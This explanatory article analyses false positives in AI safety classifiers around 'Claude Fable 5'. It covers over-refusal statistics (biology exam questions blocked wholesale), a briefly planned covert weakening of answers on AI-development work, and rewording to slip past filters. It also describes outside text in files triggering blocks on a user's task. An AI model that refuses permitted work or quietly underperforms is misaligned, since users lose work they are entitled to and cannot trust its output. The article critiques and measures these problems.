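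The final version replaced the lightweight classifier with a probe, which adds almost no computation because it reuses calculations the main model has already made. During a month of testing on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges. The system combined the probe's score with the stronger classifier's score and would have blocked fewer than one in 100 of the escalated exchanges. In an earlier test, the probe had flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other classifiers did, so it would have been a poor choice for blocking requests on its own.

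Small differences between these rates mean little, because the tests took place at different times and the researchers had calibrated the classifiers to a target rate on sample conversations. The figures also include any correct blocks, but harmful requests are such a small part of the traffic that 0.05% is effectively an upper limit on the false-positive rate.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the final result as an 87% drop from the original system. That figure compares 0.05% with the 0.38-point increase from 2025, which came from a small sample and different classifiers. The drop is about a third when measured against the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues found for the older design. The reduction in computing is much more convincing. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with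 23.7% for the 2025 system.

Even a rate of 0.05% adds up over a long task. If the requests were independent, about 2.5% of 50-request sessions and 22% of 500-request agent sessions would have at least one wrong block. Two-stage checking also can't help with harmless requests that a developer has decided to block. When Fable 5's rules covered nearly all of biology, a more accurate second check would have been more likely to block a student's biology question.

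## Why are false positives undercounted?

Developers of AI models usually publish how often their filters trigger, which can be counted automatically. They seldom publish how often the filters trigger by mistake, because a person has to judge that. Most mistaken blocks are therefore counted only as part of a larger total, or not at all. The figures for Claude Fable 5 show several ways this can happen.

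### What "less than 5% of sessions" counts

Anthropic said that Fable 5's filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes every session with a trigger, whether the cause was an attack, a harmless request that the company had decided to block, or a plain mistake. Two days later, *Anthropic splits Claude Fable 5 amid cyber risk fears* (Mitchell, 2026) quoted Varin Khera, co-founder of the security firm SECStrike.ai, as saying that Anthropic had reported "a roughly 5% false-positive rate", although the company had reported no such rate.

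Khera's version may be close to right, but nobody outside Anthropic can check, because the company published how often its filters trigger without saying how many of those sessions were harmful. Suppose the filters trigger in 450 of 10,000 sessions and miss no harmful ones. If 50 of the 450 are harmful, the filters have interrupted 400 of 9,950 harmless sessions, or about 4%. If 300 are harmful, they have interrupted 150 of 9,700, or about 1.5%.

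The 5% figure also leaves out some of what users lose. It counts a session with twenty blocks only once. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a conversation in the Claude apps stays on the weaker model after a fallback until the user switches back. One recorded fallback can therefore mean an afternoon of weaker answers, and the later requests can't trigger Fable's filters because they never reach Fable.

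Users who expect a block may not ask at all. On its help page, Anthropic advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology research. A biologist who follows that advice loses the use of the model but never triggers the filter, so the average false positive rate looks slightly better.

### How averages hide the worst-affected users

An average can stay low while one group loses almost everything. Suppose 4% of sessions concern biology and the filters interrupt 95% of them, along with 0.5% of all other sessions:

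average = 0.04 × 95% + 0.96 × 0.5% = about 4.3%

An overall interruption rate of "less than 5%" of sessions can hide a much higher rate for some users. It could be true, hypothetically, even if an accountant were interrupted in one session out of 200 and a biologist in 19 out of 20. Anthropic did launch Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked.

Outside testers found a similar pattern. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

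An anonymous test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, reported blocks by subject. It sent the model 15 questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a standard collection of multiple-choice exam questions.

| Subject | Blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
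| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120, so the questions themselves were not the problem.

The test's overall false-positive rate of 36% depends on the choice of subjects, so it is no more general than Anthropic's 5%. With only 15 questions per subject, the difference between high-school biology and virology could be chance, and a filter that blocked 5% of questions in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics would still have about a one in ten chance of blocking none of the 45. But chance can't plausibly explain why the filter blocked all 15 questions in biology and none in philosophy.

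The computer security result looks odd next to Vals AI's result. Perhaps practical security tasks triggered the filter but exam questions about security did not. If so, a "cybersecurity false-positive rate" is of little use without a description of the requests used to measure it.

### What the 85% drop measures

Like the 5%, the 85% drop in biology-related fallbacks that Anthropic reported in August covers both correct and mistaken fallbacks. Suppose 95 of every 100 biology fallbacks at launch were false positives. After the update, 15 of the 100 would remain. Even if all 85 that disappeared were false positives, the update would have helped many people but 10 of the remaining 15 fallbacks, or two thirds, would still be false positives.

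Anthropic gave the 85% as a single figure "across our product surfaces", but people use those products for different things. If the biology update changed nothing else, the drop in all fallbacks on one product would be:

drop in all fallbacks = biology's share of fallbacks × 85%

If the 85% reduction in biology fallbacks applied equally to every product and people kept asking the same questions, total fallbacks would fall by 68% on a chat app where biology causes 80% of them, but by only 17% on a programming tool where it causes 20%. These shares are invented, but they show how a programmer could notice hardly any change even if Anthropic's 85% figure is correct. Under the same assumptions, dividing the percentage drop in a product's total fallbacks by 0.85 would give an estimate of biology's share.

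### A definition that can shrink the count

Anthropic has also used "false positive" in more than one sense. Its August announcement uses the term for both content outside the classifier's scope and very low-risk requests inside the safety margin. The Fable 5.1 system card defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block" and mentions separately that the classifiers would keep blocking some benign uses out of caution.

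Under that narrower definition, a developer can reduce its false positives by broadening what it intends to block. If it intended to block everything, its false-positive rate would be zero.

On its help page for Fable 5 and 5.1, Anthropic says that as of September 2026 its false-positive rates are lowest for the classifiers covering biology, distillation and the development of frontier language models, but it gives no numbers. Blocks on toxicologists and drug designers wouldn't count as false positives under the narrower definition, because the company intends them. Under the ordinary definition they would count, and biology might be one of the worst categories.

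The 60% reduction that Anthropic announced for cybersecurity in September seems to be based on a broader definition, since it includes vulnerability searches that the earlier filter often blocked on purpose. The two September statements may therefore refer to different things.

### Why nobody labels the mistakes

When a filter blocks a harmless request, the developer's record looks just like that of a correct block. Someone has to read the conversation and judge what the user wanted before the block can be counted as a mistake. A missed attack, by contrast, may come to light because a victim complains.

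With Fable 5, Anthropic began to keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find and reduce false positives. But it made an exception for eligible business customers, who can use Fable 5.1 with no data retention until they can store the records on systems they control. That is good for privacy, but presumably leaves Anthropic with no stored conversations from those customers to review for false positives.

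User reports are a poor way to count false positives, because people can only report a problem they know about. Anthropic asks people to use a "Send feedback" button when a block seems wrong. But Fortune reported that Fable 5's original limits on AI development were hidden, and that users got deliberately weakened answers. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Because the limits were hidden, nobody could have reported a mistake. Even when users see a notice, they may struggle to identify the cause, because it may be something they never typed.

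Many people who notice a false positive probably leave without reporting it. *The Two-Sided Cost of AI Content Filters*, a blog post about content moderation, argues that a doctor whose question is blocked will close the tab instead of filing a report, so the loss may only show up weeks later as a cancelled account. Its figures are second-hand and come from payment fraud. In one survey, only 29% of fraud teams tracked false positives as a performance measure, and a quarter of wrongly declined buyers immediately switched to a competitor. Those numbers don't transfer directly to AI, but it seems likely enough that people whose requests are wrongly blocked also leave.

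When users don't report false positives, it is easy to conclude that there are none. In *Details of False Alarms* (2026), AV-Comparatives, an Austrian laboratory that tests antivirus programs, lists the arguments companies use to dispute its findings. One argument, which the laboratory rejects, is that there can't be any false positives because no user has ever reported one.

Appeals also undercount false positives. Users appealed against only about 3.5% of Anthropic's account bans in the first half of 2026, and the company overturned 42,000 bans. That would be the total number of mistakes if everyone who was wrongly banned had appealed and won. If users who didn't appeal were wrongly banned at the same rate as those who did, the total would be about 1.2 million. Neither assumption is very believable, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal, but some give up. Account bans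 are also impossible for users to miss, so appeals probably undercount less noticeable mistakes even more.

### How the choice of test prompts decides the result

A developer can avoid the labelling problem by testing a filter on prompts already known to be harmless, but the result then depends heavily on which prompts the developer chooses.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, tested 11 safeguards on six small open models, using two sets of harmless prompts. One set came from Open Assistant, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. The other came from XSTest, whose harmless prompts contain words that sound dangerous. The table gives the share of prompts that Gemma-2-9B, one of the models, fully refused with each of three safeguards.

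| Safeguard | Ordinary prompts | XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 6.4% |
| Llama Guard, a classifier | 2.8% | 5.2% |
| Perplexity check | 44.5% | 16.8% |
| Self-Defend | 14.6% | 53.2% |

The perplexity check blocks text that is statistically unusual, and Self-Defend has a model examine the request before answering. Self-Defend looks by far the worst of the three filters when tested only with XSTest, but the perplexity check looks by far the worst when tested only with ordinary conversation.

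Zhang and colleagues found that the perplexity check refused 43% to 45% of ordinary prompts on all six models, but only 12% to 20% of XSTest prompts. They don't explain this difference, which contradicts their claim that needless refusals were "consistently worse" on XSTest. The check may have refused more ordinary prompts because people type fragments, misspellings and pasted text, while test writers produce tidy sentences.

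The same safeguard looked harmless in a third kind of test. On the three models whose results the paper lists, the perplexity check left scores on mathematics and other exam questions unchanged. Largely for that reason, Zhang and colleagues recommend such checks as often the safest default for a general-purpose assistant. But few people would want an assistant that ignored more than two in five ordinary requests, however well it did in exams. The check also gave these models little protection, reducing the share of plainly worded harmful prompts they answered by at most 3.5 percentage points.

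These are small models from 2024, and no leading developer would release a filter that blocked 44% of ordinary conversation. The sample may also be smaller than the 1,000 ordinary prompts the paper reports, because the percentages rise in steps of about 0.4 points, which would fit roughly 250 prompts. Still, a gap this wide on every model is unlikely to be due to chance.

OR-Bench, the larger collection that Alotaibi and Ahmed used, is even harder. According to *The Two-Sided Cost of AI Content Filters*, it contains 80,000 safe but sensitive prompts, and some of the 25 models tested on it refused more than 99% of them. Models that refused harmful prompts more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, with a rank correlation of 0.878 (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly).

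Collections such as XSTest and OR-Bench help developers compare filters and find their weak points, but they can't show how many real requests a filter blocks, because they contain far more borderline prompts than ordinary traffic does. A sample of ordinary traffic, on the other hand, may contain so few toxicologists that a filter could block all their requests and still get an excellent score. To estimate how much false positives affect users overall, a developer has to measure each group separately and then weight the results by how much each group uses the model.

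### Who pays for a mistaken block

Developers also have less reason to count false positives because users bear most of the harm. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, made a similar argument about security advice in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009). He thought people were behaving rationally when they ignored advice about passwords, suspicious links and browser warnings, because following it took more time than it saved. The usual explanation had been that they were lazy.

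He compared a small cost that everybody pays with a larger harm that few people suffer. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users each year and each victim loses 10 hours. That averages 0.1 hours, or six minutes, per user per year. Advice that takes everyone more than about one second a day wastes more time than the attack, even if it works perfectly. More generally, if advice lowers a user's yearly chance of harm by Δ*p* and the harm would cost *H*, it is worth following only if:

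cost of following the advice < Δ*p* × *H*

Security experts tended to check only that their advice had some benefit. Herley also estimated the cost of the time users spent following it. The United States had about 180 million adults online, and he valued their time at twice the minimum wage, or $14.50 an hour. At that rate, an hour from each of them was worth $2.6 billion, and a minute a day for a year was worth $15.9 billion. He estimated the direct losses from phishing, which tricks people into revealing passwords, at $60 million a year. Having everyone inspect web addresses for a minute a day would therefore cost over 250 times as much as the losses it was meant to prevent.

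One of Herley's examples involved false positives in the strict sense. Browsers warn users when a website's security certificate has expired or doesn't match its name. Herley found no evidence that such a warning had ever saved anyone. Nearly all the warnings came from legitimate sites with badly maintained certificates, because criminals mostly didn't use certificates and so set off no warning. He concluded that, to a good approximation, all the certificate errors people saw were false positives.

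Herley's accounting of users' time applies to AI filters, but his conclusion that users may reasonably ignore the advice does not. A user can click past a warning but not a block, and the filter mainly protects other people, possibly from something much worse than a stolen password. In the earlier example of a million requests, the filter wrongly blocked about 5,000. If each mistake took five minutes of the user's time, the total would be about 417 hours, worth about $6,000 at Herley's rate, and none of it would appear in the developer's accounts.

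Some false positives also cost users money. If a biology, distillation or AI-development classifier blocks a request before Fable answers, Anthropic still charges for the request. It says this is to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, presumably because free attempts would make the filters cheaper to probe. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens (the word fragments used for billing), a blocked request that included 100,000 tokens of documents would cost the user $1. Blocks in other categories, such as cybersecurity, are free if they come before any output.

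Developers lose revenue when customers leave, but a cancelled subscription doesn't show why the customer left, so even that loss is hard to trace to the filter.

### How antivirus testers made false alarms count

Antivirus companies once had a similar incentive to ignore false alarms, because buyers compared products by how much malware they caught. Independent laboratories changed that by testing for false alarms as well as missed malware and counting both in the result. AV-Comparatives' *Spotlight on security* says the laboratory has included false positives in its public tests since August 2008, so that companies can't raise their protection scores simply by flagging more files.

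In March 2026, it tested 20 consumer products on 10,000 malware samples and a separate set of clean files. AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) found between 2 and 54 false alarms per product, with an average of 14. These are some of the results:

| Product | Malware stopped, out of 10,000 | False alarms | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-Secure | 9,998 | 19 | Advanced |
| Kaspersky | 9,997 | 2 | Advanced+ |
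| Fortect | 9,995 | 10 | Advanced+ |
| Microsoft | 9,993 | 3 | Advanced+ |
| Malwarebytes | 9,959 | 23 | Tested |
| Panda | 9,917 | 54 | Tested |

F-Secure tied for the best protection but missed the top award because of its false alarms. It stopped one more malware sample than Kaspersky but flagged 17 more harmless programs. F-Secure and Fortect both use the Avira detection engine, yet F-Secure had nearly twice as many false alarms, so a company's own settings and checks can greatly affect the number of false alarms.

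The laboratory tolerates ten false alarms before it lowers an award. It doesn't excuse errors on rarely used programs, because the same faulty rule could later flag an important file. It also admits that nobody has a complete collection of legitimate files, so the counts are useful for comparing products but don't give a worldwide rate. Such a test would also be unlikely to catch an error like McAfee's in 2010. Companies usually protect very common files or repair the damage quickly, so a test on a given day will seldom coincide with such an error.

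To earn Virus Bulletin's VB100 certification, a product must currently detect at least 75% of malicious files and wrongly flag no more than 0.05% of clean ones, or one in 2,000, according to *VB100 for vendors*. Version 1.3 of the *VB100 Methodology* required 99.5% detection. Version 1.4 replaced that standard with grades from A+ to D but kept the false-positive limit. A product can therefore miss a fifth of the malware and still pass with a low grade, but it fails if it wrongly flags one clean file in 1,000, even if it catches all the malware.

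Testers could do much of this for AI filters. They would have to agree on a set of harmless requests, which is harder than collecting clean files, but school biology and ordinary program maintenance shouldn't cause much argument. They would also have to repeat the test often, because a developer can change a filter on its own servers at any time. Vals AI has already published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one that included the fallback answers from Opus 4.8 and one that counted every refusal as a failure. The difference shows how much a user would lose on those tasks without the fallback.

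### What developers would have to publish

Outside tests can compare filters, but only the developer knows what its users ask. For outsiders to estimate the cost of false positives, it would have to publish at least the following for each product and filter:

- The number of requests, sessions and users that the filter blocked, along with the totals for each broad subject.
- A random sample of blocks, sorted into harmful requests, harmless requests that the developer meant to block, and harmless requests that it didn't.
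- Who sorted the sample, and how often they disagreed.
- How many users accepted a fallback, tried again or gave up, and roughly how much time they lost.
- The dates and the version of the filter.

The developer can do all of this without publishing anyone's conversations, and the sample can be small. Suppose a filter blocks 200,000 requests in a month, and reviewers judge 900 out of a random 1,000 to be harmless. Then about 180,000 of the blocks were false positives, with a sampling error of roughly 4,000 either way. If each one delayed a user by three minutes, users lost about 9,000 hours that month. The three-minute figure would be the weakest part of the estimate, since a blocked chat message may delay someone by a few seconds and a failed overnight task by a whole day.

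## How can a mistaken block be told apart from an outage?

Because a mistaken block depends on what a request contains and an outage does not, the best test is to change the content, keep everything else the same and see whether the failures stop. The difference matters because waiting often resolves an outage but rarely a block. Rewording a blocked request may get it past the filter.

A mistaken block and an outage can look identical from the outside. McAfee's faulty 2010 update caused a false positive that looked like an outage, because computers kept restarting and lost their network connections. People have also mistaken outages for blocks.

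### CrowdStrike, July 2024

On 19 July 2024, fourteen years after McAfee's error, the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed the Windows computers that received it. The symptoms were similar to those McAfee had caused, but CrowdStrike had not misjudged any file.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. The update contained rules for detecting attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate. These rules could refer to 21 pieces of information about an event, but the program on the customer's computer supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted any value in the 21st position, so the program never had to read it. One of the new rules required a particular value there, and when the program tried to read the missing value, it went past the end of its data into invalid memory and crashed Windows.

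A perfectly accurate rule that used the 21st position would also have crashed the computers, so CrowdStrike fixed how the program handled its data, not how it told attacks from harmless activity. It made the program supply the missing value and stopped it from reading past the end of its data. It also began releasing such updates in stages, which it said would limit the harm from crashes and, separately, from sudden rises in false positives. According to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024), about 99% of the affected software was back online ten days after the crashes.

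### Blocklists that listed everyone

Some mail servers check senders against a DNS blocklist, a public list of internet addresses linked to spam. The server looks up the sender's address, and a reply such as 127.0.0.2 means the address is on the list. Many servers reject mail from any listed address.

Joe Jared ran one of these lists, Osirusoft. In August 2003, while attackers were flooding his servers with traffic, a website owner phoned to complain that his site was on the list. The owner, writing as NSXDavid in *Osirusoft Blacklists The World*, reported that Jared was closing the service and intended to blacklist "the world" to get his point across. Jared then added an entry that matched every address, and servers that still relied on Osirusoft began to reject all their mail.

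In *relays.osirusoft.com* (2003), Jon Lewis told other network operators that this was "much worse" than emptying the list or switching off its servers. When another blocklist cut off free access, servers waited for replies that never came, so mail was late but still arrived. Jared explained on OsiruSoft's website that queries for the dead list were still flooding his company's network, and wrote, "No response means that the problem gets ignored."

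Two days after the Osirusoft list stopped working, Olson (2003) learned that people couldn't email his server. In *relays.Osirusoft.com down?*, he reports that the server was rejecting mail because of Osirusoft and concludes that the list was unavailable. He was right that the service had ended, but if the list had only been unavailable, his server would probably have accepted the mail.

The same thing happened with ORDB, another blocklist. It closed on 18 December 2006, and for 15 months queries to it timed out. On 25 March 2008, it began to list every address (Siles, 2008, *ORDB.org blocklisting all IP addresses*). Many mail servers still used it, some because their filtering software queried it by default.

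*Help, we're listed on ORDB!* (2008) explained to worried senders that they weren't on the list, and that dead blocklists block everything to get rid of leftover queries. Only the recipient's administrator could fix the problem. One user whose mail had bounced couldn't load ORDB's website and asked whether the site was down or "am I considered spam all of a sudden?" An administrator who answered him thought ORDB had been blocking everything for two years. Mikesell (2008), in *Question on mail*, corrected the administrator, explaining that the list had previously given no response and was now returning false positives.

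These were false positives from the senders' point of view, since servers rejected their harmless mail as spam. But nothing about the senders or their messages had caused the rejections, so the fix was the same as for an outage, which was to stop using the defunct service.

### Two test addresses

Administrators can tell a working blocklist from a dead one by querying two addresses. *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices* (Lewis and Sergeant, 2012) sets out the convention that a working list should always include the test address 127.0.0.2 and never include 127.0.0.1.

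| Query | Working list | Dead list | List that blocks everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 127.0.0.2 | Listed | Not listed, or no reply | Listed |
| 127.0.0.1 | Not listed | Not listed, or no reply | Listed |

Neither query is enough on its own. An administrator who checked only 127.0.0.2 would have concluded that Osirusoft was working while it was blocking every address on the internet.

Lewis and Sergeant told operators never to shut down a blocklist by making it list every address. They recommended at least a month of warnings, followed by a shutdown that makes queries time out slowly, so that administrators notice the delay but still receive their mail. They also advised mail administrators to periodically test the lists they use, because few did so. A mail server that tested 127.0.0.1 every hour could have stopped using ORDB before most of the server's users noticed anything.

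### Codes in email and on the web

A mail server answers each delivery attempt with a three-digit code. If the code starts with 4, the failure is temporary and the sending server normally tries again. If it starts with 5, the failure is permanent and the sender gets a bounce. Many servers add a dotted code, whose middle number gives the type of problem. For example, 4.3.2 means the mail system isn't accepting messages at the moment, which suggests an outage, while 5.7.1 means the server refused the message for security or policy reasons.

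Operators don't always choose these codes well. *Question on mail* (Campbell, 2008) quotes a bounce from ORDB that had the words "Spam blocked" next to the dotted code 5.3.0, which means an unspecified fault in the mail system. Some servers also deliberately give unfamiliar senders a temporary code, because a lot of spam software never retries. A temporary code is therefore good evidence of an outage, but not proof.

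Websites and AI interfaces use a different set of codes, in which the first digits mean almost the reverse. A code starting with 4 points to a problem with the request or the person making it, while one starting with 5 points to a server fault, which is often temporary. Code 503 means the server can't handle requests for now, usually because of overload or maintenance. Code 403 means the server understood the request but won't fulfil it, perhaps because of a filter or because the user lacks permission.

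On the web, code 451 means that a site is withholding something for legal reasons, though in email it means a temporary processing error. A legal order can make a service unavailable without a fault or a filter block, as US export controls did to Fable 5 in June 2026.

### What AI interfaces return

Anthropic's API reports a block as a successful request, with the HTTP status code 200 ("OK") and a stop reason of "refusal". Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* separates stop reasons, which explain why a response ended, from errors, which mean that the request failed. Anthropic's *Claude API errors* lists code 529 for an overloaded server, 500 for an internal fault, usually 504 for a timeout, and 403 for a problem with the permissions of the customer's API key.

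This design is sensible because the system worked as intended, but a company that monitors only error codes will miss every block. It will also miss refusals by the model itself, which normally arrive as ordinary answers. An empty answer may have a cause other than a block or an outage. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes returns nothing because the application has added text in the wrong place and the model treats its turn as finished.

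OpenAI signals a block in several ways. In its chat interface, the finish reason "content_filter" means that a filter removed some of the content. Other signals depend on the user's history. Companies that build on OpenAI's models can attach a code, called a safety identifier, to each of their users. If OpenAI is highly confident that one of those users has violated its policies, all of that person's later GPT-5 requests fail with the error "identifier blocked", and OpenAI can't currently reverse this. The person might well think the service was down, since even a request for a recipe would fail, but it would still work for everyone else.

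OpenAI may also hold back an answer while it runs additional checks. While they run, the user can't tell the delay from a slow connection. If the request fails the checks, the answer never starts.

| Signal | Meaning | Did the content of this request cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Email code 4.3.2 | Mail system not accepting messages | No |
| Email code 5.7.1 | Refused for security or policy reasons | Often, but the sender's address can also cause it |
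| Web code 403 | Server won't fulfil the request | Possibly |
| Web code 503 | Server temporarily unable to respond | No |
| Anthropic, code 200 with "refusal" | A classifier blocked the request or answer | Yes, including earlier text in the conversation |
| Anthropic, error 529 | Overloaded | No |
| OpenAI, "content_filter" | A filter removed content | Yes |
| OpenAI, "identifier blocked" | OpenAI has cut off this user | No, earlier requests did |

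### Which model answered

If a user requests Fable 5 from Anthropic and the response is labeled as coming from an Opus model, a filter has probably intervened, because only a classifier's block triggers Anthropic's automatic fallback. If the requested model is overloaded, the user gets an error instead.

After a fallback to the weaker model, Anthropic sends further requests in that conversation directly to that model for about an hour, without any new block. This avoids repeating a check that the conversation would probably fail again, but it can mislead someone who rewords the blocked question in the same conversation. If they get an answer, they may think the new wording worked, when Fable 5 never received it.

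An outage can also show up as a block. If the fallback model is overloaded, Anthropic doesn't try it and returns the original refusal. Users then get more refusals because capacity is short, even though the classifiers are blocking no more than before. An extra field in the response, recommending a model to try directly, is a sign that this has happened.

### A diagnostic procedure

The following steps go from the cheapest to the most laborious. Often the first one is enough.

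1. Read the code, any reason given and the name of the model that answered. Save the request ID, which support staff need to find the request.
2. Wait a few minutes and send exactly the same request again.
3. Start a new session and send a control, which is a request that nobody could consider harmful, such as sorting ten names into alphabetical order.
4. Send pairs of requests that differ only in topic, with the same model, length, format and settings. Alternate between the topics so that a brief outage affects both.
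5. Repeat the test from another account, with its owner's permission.
6. Check the company's status page.

The second step, repeating the request, may already have happened automatically. Anthropic's software development kits retry temporary failures twice by default, and Anthropic says Claude Code retries them up to ten times before showing an error. A short outage may therefore appear only as a slow answer. A successful retry suggests an outage but doesn't prove one, because a request that scores close to the classifier's threshold can be blocked on one attempt and get through on another, especially when the classifier also scores the answer.

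The control request needs to leave out everything the application normally adds. For example, Anthropic blocks requests for a copy of the model's internal reasoning, and these blocks usually occur because an application's standing instructions tell the model to write out its thoughts before answering. If those instructions accompany every request, every request may fail, whatever the user asks, and the problem will look like an outage until someone sends a request without them.

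Changing only the topic of a test request can also miss the cause. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* warned that encoded text, long hexadecimal strings and complicated instructions could set off a filter meant for weapons of mass destruction, because they resemble attempts to disguise a request. If requests on both topics fail, it's worth repeating both in plain text before concluding that there is an outage.

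A new session matters because earlier text can keep triggering the filter. yurukusa (2026), in *Claude Code blocked your legitimate work as a "cyber" policy violation?*, described sessions so stuck that even "ok" led to another block. yurukusa sells a newsletter about such problems, but the account fits Loukides's experience with his news digest. yurukusa also sensibly recommends sending the same message to another model, since showing that it fails on one and passes on the other makes a report clear.

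The status page is the last thing to check because it may be hours out of date, as Google's was when Gmail's spam checks failed. It may also never list a filter that wrongly blocks a small share of requests.

Taken together, the results usually point to one cause:

| What fails | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Everything, on every account | Outage |
| A similar share of every topic | Partial outage or overload |
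| Everything on one account | Account restriction, spending limit or expired key |
| Everything in one session, but not in a new one | Block triggered by earlier text |
| Everything from one application, but not the control | The application's instructions, or a bug in it |
| One topic, on several accounts | Filter |

### A worked example

A company that handles many requests can run the same comparison on its own records. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests normally fail, but one morning 90 of 1,000 do. The total can't show why, so the company sorts the requests by topic.

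| Topic | Requests | Failed | Failure rate | Expected failures if topic made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 100 | 80 | 80% | 9 |
| Everything else | 900 | 10 | 1.1% | 81 |
| Total | 1,000 | 90 | 9% | 90 |

The failure rate for everything else has hardly changed, but biology requests are failing 72 times as often. The content of the biology requests is almost certainly the cause, because chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large and an ordinary outage would have affected the other 900 requests as well.

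The company should still rule out other differences between the two groups. The biology requests might all come from one laboratory with an expired key, or they might include long documents that cause timeouts. The company can check the first possibility by comparing biology requests from several customers, and the second by comparing biology requests with equally long requests on other subjects. If 60 requests on other subjects were just as long and only one failed, length isn't the problem.

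The company should also look at the previous day's mix of topics. If the laboratory became a customer that morning, the filter may have been blocking 80% of biology requests for months, and the company would be seeing a change in its traffic rather than in the filter.

With Anthropic's interface, the company might not have noticed anything. The 80 blocks would arrive with status code 200, so a chart of server errors would stay at 1%, and the company would have to count stop reasons to see the rise.

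### Was the block a mistake?

The test shows that a filter blocked the 80 biology requests, but not that the blocks were mistaken. Correct blocks repeat just as reliably as mistaken ones and depend on the topic in the same way.

The other signals don't settle the question either. A category such as "cyber" or "bio" in Anthropic's interface identifies the classifier's area of concern, but Anthropic's documentation warns that harmless work can trigger the classifier. An answer from another model is also weak evidence, because developers deliberately put looser filters around less capable models.

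Only a person who reads the blocked requests can determine whether a block was a mistake. The reviewer needs the whole conversation, including any files, as well as the developer's written rules and, for work such as penetration testing, evidence that the user had permission. A reviewer who sees only blocked requests may start to assume they are all suspicious, so it helps to mix in some that the filter allowed and hide which ones were blocked. Two reviewers should judge at least part of the sample independently, because their disagreement may come from a problem with the rules rather than the classifier.

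A mistaken block is much easier to tell apart from an outage if the operator records the reason for each block. Lewis and Sergeant recommended that blocklist operators keep an audit trail for every listing, preferably a public one, though they accepted that operators might hide details that would help spammers. AI developers have the same conflict, because a precise explanation of a block would help an attacker reword the request.

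When a filter blocks a control request, which people have already agreed is harmless, the mistake takes very little review to identify. A developer can run a few hundred control requests through the complete system after each update and catch gross errors within minutes. A person would still need to review borderline requests.

### The hidden limits on Fable 5

These methods all rely on the user noticing that something failed. For about two days in June 2026, Anthropic had a safeguard that gave users no sign that it was active. Fable 5 launched on 9 June with a system card stating that the model would give weaker help with requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing specialised chips.

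There would be no fallback or notice. Anthropic listed three ways to weaken the answers: changing the prompt before it reached the model, adjusting the model's internal activity, and using small trained modifications to the model.

Jonathon Ready runs a small travel app and trains some of its AI components himself. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Ready (2026) argued that after a bad answer he couldn't tell whether the model was confused, the problem was unsolvable or the hidden policy had taken effect. Anthropic said the policy would not affect most coding work. Willison (2026), commenting under the same title, quoted the company's estimate that the affected traffic would come mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Ready might never have triggered the policy, but he had no way to confirm that.

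The diagnostic procedure would not have helped him much. The code would have been normal, the response would have listed Fable 5 as the model, and the control would have worked. Varying the topic could reveal a drop in quality, but only over many tasks with checkable answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 80% to 60%, he would need about 80 tasks with the limits and 80 without them. He could not have run that comparison on the same tasks, because the public had no version of Fable 5 without the limits, and tasks on another topic might have been easier. With a visible fallback, he would have known after one request that his work was affected.

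Anthropic wanted to limit this work because it was concerned about speeding up other developers, who might build equally dangerous systems without adequate safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but Anthropic argued that enforcing the ban with classifiers would avoid helping the developers most willing to break it.

Anthropic gave more practical reasons for hiding the limit in a statement from its developer account, which Willison (2026) reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. The company said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said it could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it quickly "with very few false positives".

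Someone who sees a notice when a request is blocked can reword the request until the notice disappears, so the developer has to block a wider range of wording, which catches more harmless requests. A hidden limit can stay narrow because it gives no such feedback. But people it affects by mistake don't get that feedback either, and they may spend days looking for a fault in their own work. A few hidden false positives could do more harm than a larger number of visible ones.

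Anthropic reversed the decision on 10 June, after a day of criticism from researchers and developers. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said. The company would now visibly send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and tell software developers why. It revised the system card on 11 June to describe the new arrangement.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the spokesperson also warned that users might see more false positives as Anthropic refined the classifiers. The company's later claim of few false positives in this category means little, because the classifier affects so little traffic. At Anthropic's original estimate of 0.03%, the limits would have produced at most 300 false positives per million requests, even if every limit was applied by mistake.

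### Blocks that outsiders trigger

Sometimes an outsider causes the block. After the blocklist blackholes.us closed, a different company received the internet addresses its servers had used. The SANS Internet Storm Center reported that the company grew tired of the leftover queries and set up a server that identified every sender as a spammer. The company apparently just wanted the queries to stop, but someone with worse intentions could do the same with an abandoned list's domain name. Lewis and Sergeant therefore advised operators to keep the name registered indefinitely.

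AI filters are open to similar interference because they may read files, web pages and messages that the user didn't write. Anyone who can add text to them might be able to make a filter stop the user's work. The user would see an agent fail partway through a harmless task, perhaps only on certain days or with certain documents. To find the cause, they can run the task in a new session without the outside material, then add it back one piece at a time.

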